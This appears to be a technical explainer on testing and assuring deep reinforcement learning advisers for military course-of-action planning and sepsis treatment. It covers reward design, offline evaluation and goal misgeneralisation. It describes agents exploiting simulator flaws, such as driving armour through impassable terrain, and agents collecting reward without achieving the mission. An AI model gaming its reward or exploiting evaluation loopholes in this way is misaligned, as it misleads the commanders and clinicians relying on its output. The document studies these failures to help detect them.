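# Assurance and failure detection for deep reinforcement learning agents in military and crisis decision support

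## How deep reinforcement learning agents are trained and used as advisers

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives a description of a situation, takes an action, gets a numerical score and tries again, usually inside a simulator and often millions of times. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns the agent's observations into actions. The approach became famous through games, and an agent built by OpenAI defeated the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after ten months of training (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021, *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*).

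Military researchers then asked whether the same methods could help a commander plan. They usually work on the course of action, a candidate plan for which units go where, when, and against what. Emergency managers face similar problems, such as moving crews and pumps around a flooding city hour by hour. Earlier planning software relied on hand-written rules or hand-built optimisation models. According to Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021), in *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, each new weapon or tactic forced a long and expensive rewrite of such models, which a system that learns from simulated experience might avoid. Newer US planning tools rely largely on language models. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe the generative systems in recent Army planning experiments as largely language-based, and Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*,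 lists language models among the foundations of Thunderforge, a theatre-level planning project.

A trained agent's score measures its performance in a simulator under a particular set of rewards. Improper behaviour is defined separately, as actions or advice that break a stated safety, legal or mission requirement, regardless of the reward they earn.

### States, actions and rewards

Corbett's small prototype, built at the US Military Academy at West Point, illustrates the basic terms. A squad of about ten simulated soldiers must destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a replica of a training village in California. The state is everything true of the simulation at a given moment, including what the squad cannot know. An observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, here only its own coordinates and the expected position of the objective. An action is a move available to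 the agent, such as a step in some direction or a shot. An episode is one complete run, from the starting situation to victory, defeat or a time limit.

After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. The return is the total from some moment onward, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return from the start of an episode:

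$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The expectation averages over chance events, any randomness in the policy, and the scenario distribution, which is the range of starting situations and conditions and how often each occurs. A policy can therefore score well on average and still do badly in a rare situation.

The discount factor affects how an agent behaves. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a reason to reach it sooner. Goecks and colleagues describe simulated infantry-style engagements in which the choice of discount factor steered attackers towards different principles of war, such as massing their forces.

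Corbett's results show that an agent can accumulate reward without accomplishing its mission. The agent earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed, lost similar amounts for its own casualties, and gained 0.002 for every decision that brought it closer to the enemy. After 3.8 hours of training on one desktop machine, the average score had settled at 7.75, but the squad had killed nobody. Corbett attributes this to a local optimum, in which training settled early on routes that were better than similar routes but worse than what a human leader could plan.

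The reward table suggests a second explanation, that the learning algorithm worked but the rewards were badly chosen. An agent that kills no one can earn a positive reward only from the bonus for approaching. Over an episode of 5,000 decisions, that bonus can reach 10, slightly more than the 9.5 for wiping out a ten-soldier squad. Discounting further weakens the incentive to fight, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a victory 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.01% of its full value. Corbett's experiments do not show whether this explanation is right, but the highest-scoring of the five training variants also killed no one, which is consistent with it.

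### Two routes to a policy

Value-based methods learn to predict returns and derive the policy from the predictions. For each action available in a situation, the network estimates the return from taking it and then acting well. After every step, the algorithm compares the estimate for the chosen action with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. Over many episodes, these updates pass information about late rewards back to the early decisions that led to them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the resulting policy as implicit, meaning that the agent takes the action with the highest estimated return.

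Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The network outputs a probability for each action, the agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm shifts the network's weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. These updates are noisy because a bad move can be reinforced when it precedes a victory that had other causes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, explains the common remedy, called actor-critic training, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how good each situation is. The algorithm then reinforces an action according to its advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the critic's estimate.

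The Army agents described below and Corbett's agent use actor-critic training. Whichever method the designers choose, the reward is the only description of the mission that training uses. A legal restriction or a commander's unstated preference therefore affects the policy only if someone writes it into the reward or blocks the forbidden actions.

### From acting to advising

The same neural network can be used in an agent that acts or one that recommends. Its output either goes straight to a vehicle, a weapon or a simulated unit, or goes to a person who may follow, change or reject it. Narayanan and colleagues planned for two kinds of advice, detailed plans before combat and suggestions during it. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), a study of a command agent based on the game StarCraft II, also starts from the idea of a commander's assistant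 that proposes courses of action.

Having a person review the agent's advice does not guarantee safety, because a bad recommendation that the person accepts has the same effect as a bad order. To catch one, the reviewer needs time to examine the advice, information that the agent lacks, and enough confidence to disagree. Time pressure takes away the time and weakens the confidence. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) highlights automation bias, the tendency to assume that an automated system is right even when one's own senses indicate otherwise, and cites the Patriot and Aegis weapon systems among the documented cases. It also points to the organisation around the operator. A headquarters that expects software to speed up decisions may cut staff or shorten deadlines, leaving nobody with enough time to check a plan.

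During training, the policy reacts to events at every step, but a written plan fixes in advance the actions the policy took in response to simulated events. Staff who adopt the plan get the route and timing without the policy's ability to react, so the policy's good results in simulation may not carry over to the plan.

### The Army's "AI associate"

The fullest public account of such an adviser comes from the US Army Research Laboratory and a contractor, Cole Engineering Services. In *Peering Through the Fog of War*, Park, Logie and colleagues (2022) set out to build an "AI associate" that would offer a brigade staff alternatives to its own plan. The test case was Tiger Claw, a five-hour exercise scenario from an Army officers' course. In it, a stronger Blue force must cross a dry river bed, seize several objectives and neutralise a defending Red force. Each side has 13 units.

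The battles ran in OpSim, a simulator that Cole Engineering designed to connect to the Army's command software. It can run the five-hour scenario 270 times in just under three seconds, changing the seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) between repetitions. At each step the agent received 481 observations, 37 for each Blue unit, including damage, supplies, position and the types of enemy equipment within sensor range. It chose from 14 actions for moving and firing. The researchers masked actions that made no sense, such as firing without an acquired target.

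The reward had several parts, each scaled to lie between −2 and 2. The agent gained points for neutralising enemy equipment and lost points when its own equipment was destroyed. It also lost points while units were away from their assigned objectives, and when units without an objective moved. In an earlier version of the reward, which Narayanan and colleagues published in full, the agent lost 1 point for each destroyed friendly unit and 0.01 points per step for each kilometre a unit was short of its goal. For a unit 10 kilometres away, ten steps of delay therefore reduced the reward as much as the unit's destruction, leaving discounting aside. No doctrine sets this trade-off between delay and losses, so a designer has to choose it.

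Training used advantage actor-critic, with a network that had a memory of earlier steps. One hundred parallel workers on a Defense Department supercomputer ran for two weeks and collected about a million battles, which amounts to more than five centuries of simulated fighting. Park and colleagues watched recordings from several points along the way:

| Battles completed | Behaviour of the Blue force |
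|---|---|
| 0 | Units scatter at random from their starting area |
| 30,000 | Apache helicopters attack from the air; ground units fail to reach their objectives |
| 420,000 | An armour company advances and calls for artillery fire |
| 950,000 | Armour takes a northern route, and Blue completes the mission |

The study's main finding is the northern route, which differed from the human-written plan in both path and timing. An armour company swung north to avoid detection and struck the Red artillery early. In 10 evaluation runs, Blue destroyed the whole Red force. Most Blue units finished fully capable, and losses among the scouts and one armour platoon stayed below 20 per cent.

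Ten runs can show that a plan is worth examining, but they give little evidence of how often it fails. Even if all ten were independent successes, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in four, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. One hundred independent successes would lower that bound to about 3 per cent, but only for this scenario. The team's earlier OpSim agent was run 100 times and compared with a commander that followed doctrinal rules. Goecks and colleagues report that average Blue casualties fell from about 4 to 0.4, while Red casualties rose from 5.4 to 8.4. The 2022 figures describe only the agent's plan, with no such baseline for comparison.

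Park and colleagues present the plan as unbiased because training began from random behaviour and used no human examples. But people supplied the objectives and the reward, and they also wrote the single plan that Red followed in these experiments. The researchers had tried letting both sides learn, but each kept adapting to the other, which made the results hard to analyse. The northern route is a good answer to Red's one plan, but it might not work against a better-prepared enemy. The researchers sensibly suggest using the discovery to strengthen Red's plan.

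The paper describes several obstacles to using the prototype in a real headquarters. Estimates of enemy strength will be wrong, weather will change which ground is passable, and reports from friendly units will depend on unreliable communications. The agent would then face distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Training had varied neither the terrain nor the equipment. The agent also had complete knowledge of every Blue unit, which no real command post has, and its goals left out tasks such as maintaining supplies and gathering intelligence. Park and colleagues add that training had exposed unexpected behaviour in the simulator. Goecks and colleagues had already warned that learned policies would sacrifice units whenever doing so improved the final score, and that penalties meant to prevent this were hard to balance against the other goals.

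Corbett's squad experiment, published in November 2026, limits training to six hours on a single local machine, because small-unit leaders often have no more time than that to plan. The agent must train from scratch for each mission. Corbett concludes that reinforcement learning alone is probably insufficient for planning on that timescale, and proposes a variant, not yet tested, that would start from the leader's own plan and improve it.

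### Comparison with classical optimisation

An adviser of this kind has to be better than the tools a staff already has. For mission planning, the established tool is operations research, in which analysts write a problem as a mathematical model and solve for the best answer. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on a common air force task, routing a group of aircraft through defended enemy airspace. The learned planner typically did worse. This did not surprise the researchers, because the problem is well posed when the threats are known and stay put, and optimisation methods exist for such problems.

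Reinforcement learning has an advantage over route optimisation when an unexpected air defence site appears mid-flight. The optimised route is then out of date, and the planner has to set up the problem and solve it again. A trained policy has done most of its computing beforehand and only needs to process the new observation. Scholl and colleagues therefore recommend reinforcement learning, initially for uncrewed aircraft, as an aid that can produce an updated flight plan in seconds rather than minutes. The plan may be second-rate, but it gives operators time to work out a better one by their usual methods.

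This role is modest and plausible, but it uses the agent when people have the least time to judge its output, so much of the checking has to happen earlier. Another RAND study, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), examined the more ambitious goal of supporting operational command and advised the Pentagon to begin with narrow problems. Larger tasks require more training data, and people are unlikely to trust advice about processes too large for them to evaluate.

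### What checking an agent involves

Testing runs the agent through chosen scenarios and uses a rule, called the test oracle, to decide whether each run passed. Verification proves mathematically that a policy satisfies a stated property for every input within a stated range. In monitoring, a separate component observes the agent during use and can raise an alarm or hand over control. Assurance assembles evidence from these methods into a structured argument, called the assurance case, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

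## Training data, simulators and historical records

Agents learn either from simulators or from records of past human decisions, and later checks have to allow for the gaps in both. Errors in a simulator also make the tests run in it less reliable. If the simulator lets tanks cross a ravine that is impassable in reality, a plan that sends them across will pass.

### Why learning by trial takes so many episodes

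An untrained agent acts at random, and its training algorithm cannot improve it until some action changes the reward. That can take a very long time when reward is sparse, for example a single score at the end of a mission. If success required one particular sequence of five actions, and the agent had 14 options at each step, as the Army's agent did, random play would find the sequence about once in $14^5$, or 537,824, attempts. Real missions have more than one winning sequence, but they last much longer than five steps.

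Once the agent succeeds, the algorithm must determine which actions contributed to the success. Park and colleagues trained the Army's "AI associate" for 285 million steps over 950,000 battles, which is 300 decisions per battle, or one per simulated minute. The result of each battle is a single piece of evidence about all 300 decisions, most of which probably made little difference. To identify those that mattered, the algorithm has to compare many battles in which the decisions varied.

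At five hours each, the 950,000 battles amount to about 540 years of fighting, which only simulation can supply. Although OpSim runs more than 100,000 times faster than real time, Park and colleagues estimated that training without parallel computing would have taken months. In an earlier version of the exercise, built on the game StarCraft II, Goecks and colleagues could run 12,800 battles a day on 35 processors, but their agents still needed at least five days to reach a satisfactory standard. These delays matter for assurance because developers must retrain the agents to see the effect of each correction to the reward.

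Designers can shorten an agent's search for a good policy by giving it part of the solution. Park and colleagues did this by putting the objective locations from the operations order into the reward. They could also have saved a lot of training time by starting from a policy that imitated a human expert, but they wanted plans that people had not thought of. AlphaStar, which mastered the full game of StarCraft II, learned partly from hundreds of thousands of replays by expert players, but no army is likely to have a comparable collection of records from brigade battles.

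### What a simulator leaves out

The StarCraft version of the Army's exercise shows how rough a fast simulator can be. Goecks and colleagues gave the game's science-fiction units military symbols and adjusted their speed, range, damage and health. They took speeds from the operations order and weapon ranges from open sources. Most units had one weapon, whereas a real company has several. The team estimated damage and health to make the fight challenging for both sides, so casualty figures partly reflect that aim.

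Blue units attacked or defended themselves only when the agent ordered them to. This does no harm in a simulator that delivers every order, but a real unit that loses radio contact carries on under its own commander, and the agent never had to plan for that. The enemy either followed a script or launched an all-out attack controlled by the game's built-in program, and neither kind of enemy learned from earlier defeats. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) argue that this is a general problem with evidence from games. Game-playing programs become superhuman by exploiting regularities, and in military tasks both nature and the enemy disrupt those regularities.

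Flaws in a simulator do more damage when it trains an agent than when it trains people. An officer who notices that the software lets tanks drive through a cliff will probably report it. A learning algorithm reinforces whatever earns reward, so if an error favours the agent's side, the agent tends to learn a plan that exploits it. In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found that their agent was moving armoured units across terrain that should have stopped them. The incentive could be large, since crossing the dry river bed in the StarCraft version earned 10 points, as much as destroying an enemy unit.

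According to Goecks and colleagues, such exploits often go unnoticed until someone carefully studies the finished policy. The score does not reveal them, because it rises just as it would for a sound plan. Fixing each loophole improves the simulator but does not show how many remain. The team also recommends varying the terrain, equipment and starting positions during training, and describes the amount of variation needed as an open question.

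In RAND's 2024 risk assessment, Bunch and colleagues found that demand for data grows with the task and may exceed what the US Defense Department can supply for all but narrow uses. Broader applications also need larger simulation models and precise definitions of more complicated training tasks. The researchers found many published remedies for individual difficulties, but none that covered all the difficulties a broad military application would probably face.

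This is a judgement about feasibility rather than a measured limit, and cheaper computing weakens part of it, since a bigger computer could run more battles than the Army did. Scholl and colleagues add that connecting a learning algorithm to an existing simulator is a one-time cost, which the Air Force could share with its partners. But neither cheaper computing nor sharing that cost provides the facts a simulator needs, such as how a particular enemy reacts when outflanked, and a simulator of a whole theatre of war would need a great many of them.

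### Learning from past decisions

When no trustworthy simulator exists, an agent can learn from records of what people did and what happened next. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. Medicine is a useful test of the method because hospitals keep detailed records and cannot let a program experiment on patients. Much of the work concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ dysfunction. Doctors treating it must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give.

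An agent that learns from records cannot try an action to see what happens, so it cannot correct its mistakes about rare actions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applied a standard algorithm to the records of intensive care patients with sepsis and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained almost no examples of minimal treatment for such patients, so the algorithm rated it above treatments with known bad results.

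The same gap makes the finished policy hard to assess. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy, $\pi_e$, from decisions that people made under an old one, $\pi_b$, here the doctors' usual practice. The basic method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done:

$$\hat{V}(\pi_e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t^n \mid s_t^n)}{\pi_b(a_t^n \mid s_t^n)}$$

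Here $N$ is the number of patients, $R_n$ is the return for patient $n$, and $a_t^n$ and $s_t^n$ are that patient's treatment and condition at step $t$. Each fraction compares the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment with the doctors' probability. If the new policy gives all its probability to one treatment at each step, a single disagreement with the recorded treatments makes the patient's weight zero and the record drops out.

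Suppose doctors chose the recommended option half the time at each of ten steps. The chance that a record matches the recommendations at every step is $1/2^{10}$, or one in 1,024, so about 20 of 20,000 records would match. If a fifth of those patients died, the 95 per cent margin of error on the death rate would be about 18 percentage points either way. This evaluation could not detect the effect of a treatment that saved one patient in twenty, which would be a major advance.

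Gottesman and colleagues encountered almost exactly this problem. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had any weight under the learned policy. Those patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had any weight.

Weighted versions of the formula divide by the sum of the weights instead of $N$, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. Doubly robust versions add a model that predicts outcomes. Both help, but neither can provide evidence about decisions that nobody made. In the sepsis data, one weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all others, because the only records that matched it came from patients healthy enough to need neither fluid nor vasopressor.

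Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that historical data are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. This seriously limits the use of such data in military planning. If no staff in a set of exercise records had tried anything like the Army agent's northern route, every record would have a weight of zero and the plan could not be evaluated this way.

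### The "AI Clinician"

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, the best-known sepsis policy. The policy sorts patients into 750 states and recommends doses for each four-hour period. It predates most deep learning work on sepsis and uses a table of states instead of a neural network, but later deep learning systems face the same evaluation problem.

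Two findings supported the original claim. Weighted importance sampling gave the policy a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. Best Practice AI's *Researchers develop a model to provide individualised and clinically interpretable treatment decisions* reports that patients in a large validation group also died less often when their doses matched the recommendations. In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London announced plans for hospital trials and a commercial product.

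The comparison of death rates is weak evidence. Three of the AI Clinician's builders had reason to know this, because they had co-authored a 2018 study by Gottesman and colleagues, published six months earlier, that examined this kind of comparison. The researchers plotted deaths against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended. The plot was U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agreed. Policies that picked doses at random or never treated anyone produced similar curves. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a plot like this can mostly reflect how sick the patients were.

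Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the statistical estimate. In most of their repeated calculations, a policy of giving no drugs scored better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the estimate for a no-drug policy counts only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not benefit from this bias, since it recommends higher vasopressor doses on average than doctors give. They also objected that their critics had used a small part of the data to build a different model. Both sides agreed that the system was not ready to treat patients.

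The AI Clinician differs greatly from a no-drug policy, as Komorowski and colleagues say, but this does not solve the problem of small samples. They point out that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of doctors had chosen the recommended action. That may be enough to judge a single decision, but at exactly 5 per cent per step, only one record in 8,000 would match the recommendations for three steps in a row.

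A second check in the reply has a similar weakness. The team used its model to generate 2.5 million artificial patient histories, in which 22.47 per cent of patients died, against 22.5 per cent in the real data. The artificial patients received the treatments that doctors usually gave, so the close match shows that the model reproduces existing care but gives little evidence of what would happen under the AI Clinician's recommendations.

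### Evaluations from 2026

Fitted Q-evaluation trains a separate model to predict the return of a fixed policy, and it can learn from every patient's records. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) applied it to 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry, with two decisions per patient about drugs that prevent clots. Even with so few decisions, importance sampling had an effective sample of 0.21 per cent of the patients, or about 94 people, which was too small for a reliable estimate. Under one of the reward designs, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that the learned policy outperformed the doctors by 0.0101 on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). The result also passed a standard check for hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both treatment and outcome.

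The apparent improvement came largely from the reward, which depended on each patient's disability after three months. That disability reflects how ill the patient was on arrival as well as how well the treatment worked. Rhee trained models to predict the outcomes from facts known before treatment, and then rewarded the policy only for results better than predicted. The advantage fell by three quarters to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rhee estimates that the correction may remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, which would not explain a fall that large.

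Rhee also tested a cruder shortcut, reading a policy's value directly from the trained agent's own predictions. Across about 450 training runs, these values were 5 to 131 times as large as the fitted Q-evaluation estimates. Rhee's review found three prominent clinical studies, including the AI Clinician paper, that did not report a fitted Q-evaluation. The stroke results show that a highly significant result can disappear after a reasonable change to the reward, but they do not prove that the AI Clinician's sepsis policy is bad.

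Sepsis records include cases where doctors withdrew vasopressors from dying patients as part of end-of-life care, and an agent trained on these records can learn to copy the withdrawal without learning the reason for it. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes this problem and found that standard evaluation failed to detect it, because such evaluation gives good scores to agents that closely imitate what doctors did.

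Sorting patient records into fixed time periods can mislead an agent. Hospital staff act at irregular moments, but most studies group events into periods that are usually four hours long. If a patient's blood sugar drops and a nurse then changes the insulin dose within the same period, the processed record can make the change look like the cause of the drop. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* compared agents trained on natural timings with agents trained on resampled data, using a simple navigation game and a diabetes simulator. Resampling made all three offline training methods perform worse in the game, and the diabetes results suggested the same. An earlier version, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), explains that off-policy evaluation may miss the damage because it uses the same processed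 data. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun obtained the best and most stable results with steps of one or two hours.

Comparison with a weak baseline can also make an agent look better than it is. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to medical AI studies, criticises a study of when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor drug, for comparing its agent with simple rules such as waiting until 12 hours after the onset of shock. Current evidence favours starting earlier, and six hours would have been a fairer rule. The study also included no simpler model, so readers cannot tell how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

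*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that a language model guided by offline value estimates scored 0.214 above doctors on patients held back from training, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The score is a doubly robust estimate, and fitted Q-evaluation agreed with it. That agreement offers limited reassurance because both methods use the same records and reward. If the reward partly measures how ill patients were at the start, as it did in Rhee's data, both estimates can be wrong in the same direction.

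Tests on new patients would provide much stronger evidence. According to a trial description on the website Syfrah, the AI Clinician's developers first ran it in "shadow mode", presenting batches of patient data to off-duty doctors, and then planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. Most studies in the field, however, develop models without evaluating them prospectively, according to *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026).

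### Learned simulators

A world model is a network that learns to predict what will happen next, so that an agent can practise on the predictions instead of on real patients or a slow simulator. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, gives the example of MedDreamer, which learns from health records how patients' conditions change and then tests treatment strategies on predicted outcomes. This approach can reduce how many real interactions an agent needs and how much dangerous experimentation takes place. In military planning, it could reduce how many battles a simulator like OpSim has to run.

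Training can exploit errors in a learned model just as it exploits a hole in a map. Gottesman and colleagues found an example in their 2018 sepsis study, where survival scored 100 points and death scored −100, with later results discounted. The doctors' policy scored about 30. In a model built from the training records, the learned policy scored about 70. That score would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

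*Medical world models* therefore recommends limiting such policies according to the model's uncertainty and clinical plausibility, and testing them prospectively. A world model trained on OpSim battles would inherit any errors in how OpSim models terrain and the enemy, and add its own. A world model trained on records of real exercises would have few examples of plans that the participating staffs had not thought to try.

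## Overfitting to scenarios and misleading cues

Even in a faultless simulator, an agent learns only about the scenarios its designers run. The Army's "AI associate", for example, trained only on the Tiger Claw scenario. An agent overfits when it learns what is peculiar to its training scenarios instead of what would also work in similar ones.

### The generalisation gap

To measure overfitting, researchers keep some scenarios out of training and compare the agent's results on the two sets. If $J(\pi,\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ over repeated runs of scenario $\theta$, the generalisation gap is:

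$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi,\theta_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim D}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right]$$

The first term is the average over the $n$ training scenarios. The second is the average over the whole scenario distribution $D$, which testers estimate by running the agent in scenarios it was not trained on. The training return gives only the first term, so a policy that has memorised the right moves for each training scenario can score as high as one that would find good moves in any scenario.

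Choosing between agents by training return can favour the one that performs worse in new scenarios. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent trained on 100 levels of the game solved 99 per cent of those levels but only 67 per cent of new ones. A similar agent trained on 16,000 levels solved 89 per cent of its training levels and 88 per cent of new ones.

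The gap reliably shows when an agent has memorised scenarios. It is much less useful for detecting an agent that relies on a cue that happened to coincide with success throughout training, or one that has adapted to the habits of a single fixed opponent. New scenarios from the same source usually contain the same cue and opponent, so such an agent can have a gap of zero and still fail in use.

### How many scenarios an agent needs

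In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only reward. A program builds each level from a seed, so new levels are practically unlimited. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets, and also tried a deeper network taken from the IMPALA training system.

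| Training levels | Basic network: training / new levels solved (%) | Deeper network: training / new levels solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 |

With the basic network, overfitting was substantial below 4,000 training levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Agents with few levels still had plenty of practice. The agent with unlimited levels played about two million of them, so at a similar pace the 100-level agent would have played each of its levels about 20,000 times. The Army agent's battles were more like those repeats than like new levels, because only the random events differed between battles.

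The 4,000 figure comes from one game and one network. In a maze game from the same study, a sizeable gap between training and test scores remained even with 20,000 training mazes. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2020) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, using training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In a few games the gap was small only because the agents did badly on both training and test levels, so testers need to look at both scores as well as the gap.

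Another Procgen experiment more closely resembles how a headquarters might train an agent on one rehearsed operation. The agents played the levels in a fixed order, moving to the next only after completing the last. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, which looked like steady progress. When the researchers shuffled the order, the agents' performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

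### Goal misgeneralisation

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" therefore earned the same reward on both training and new levels, so measuring the generalisation gap could not show which one an agent had learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by moving the coin to a random place. The trained agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

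Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one that earned reward in training. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. A commander would probably notice a plan that was failing, but a well-coordinated advance to the wrong place is harder to spot, and the agent's competence can make it more damaging.

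The CoinRun agent failed because its training levels gave it no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand wall. Its reward described the task correctly, and the agent scored poorly by that reward once the coin moved, so this fault differs from the badly chosen reward that may explain the behavior of Corbett's squad. A planner could learn the same kind of shortcut if the objectives in every training scenario lay just beyond a river crossing. It might then send its units across the river regardless of what they had been ordered to seize.

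Langosco and colleagues found other shortcuts of this kind. An agent rewarded for reaching a yellow line in a maze was tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the trials that counted. In another game, the reward came from opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so an agent could do well by collecting keys whenever it could. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A planner trained in battles where ammunition was always short might also hoard it when supplies were plentiful.

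Raw success rates can make such a failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent trained in the usual way picked up the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. A character running to the right will often bump into a coin in its path. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

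Rare counterexamples in training can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. But in one of Langosco's mazes, where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area. Designers therefore have to test whether they have added enough variation.

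Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why ordinary training may not fix the problem. Suppose the return in every scenario lies between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the shortcut require different actions in a fraction $\alpha$ of training scenarios. A policy that always follows the shortcut then has an average return at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. In practice, training stops at a policy within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can end with the shortcut policy. For example, if the goal and the shortcut require different actions in one scenario in a hundred, a policy that fails every such scenario can still average 0.99. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, so it is compatible with the finding that 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun.

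### HackAtari

Most tests of generalisation make a task different or harder, so an agent's failure can be attributed to the new demands. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) mostly made the tasks easier. Their software, HackAtari, alters the memory of Atari console games to change colours, freeze moving objects or remove enemies. They took agents trained on the original versions of 17 games and tested them on about 30 variations without retraining.

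In Pong, a table-tennis game, agents can learn to track the opponent's paddle as a shortcut for tracking the ball. The computer opponent follows a simple rule that moves its paddle up or down towards the ball's height, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents learn to use this cue. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the shortcut. In the variation, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. The score of DQN, a value-based agent, fell from 19 to −15 on a scale from −21 to 21.

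The table gives average scores on five variations for agents trained with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, and IMPALA, which gathers experience on many machines at once.

| Game and change | PPO: original → changed | IMPALA: original → changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stays still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
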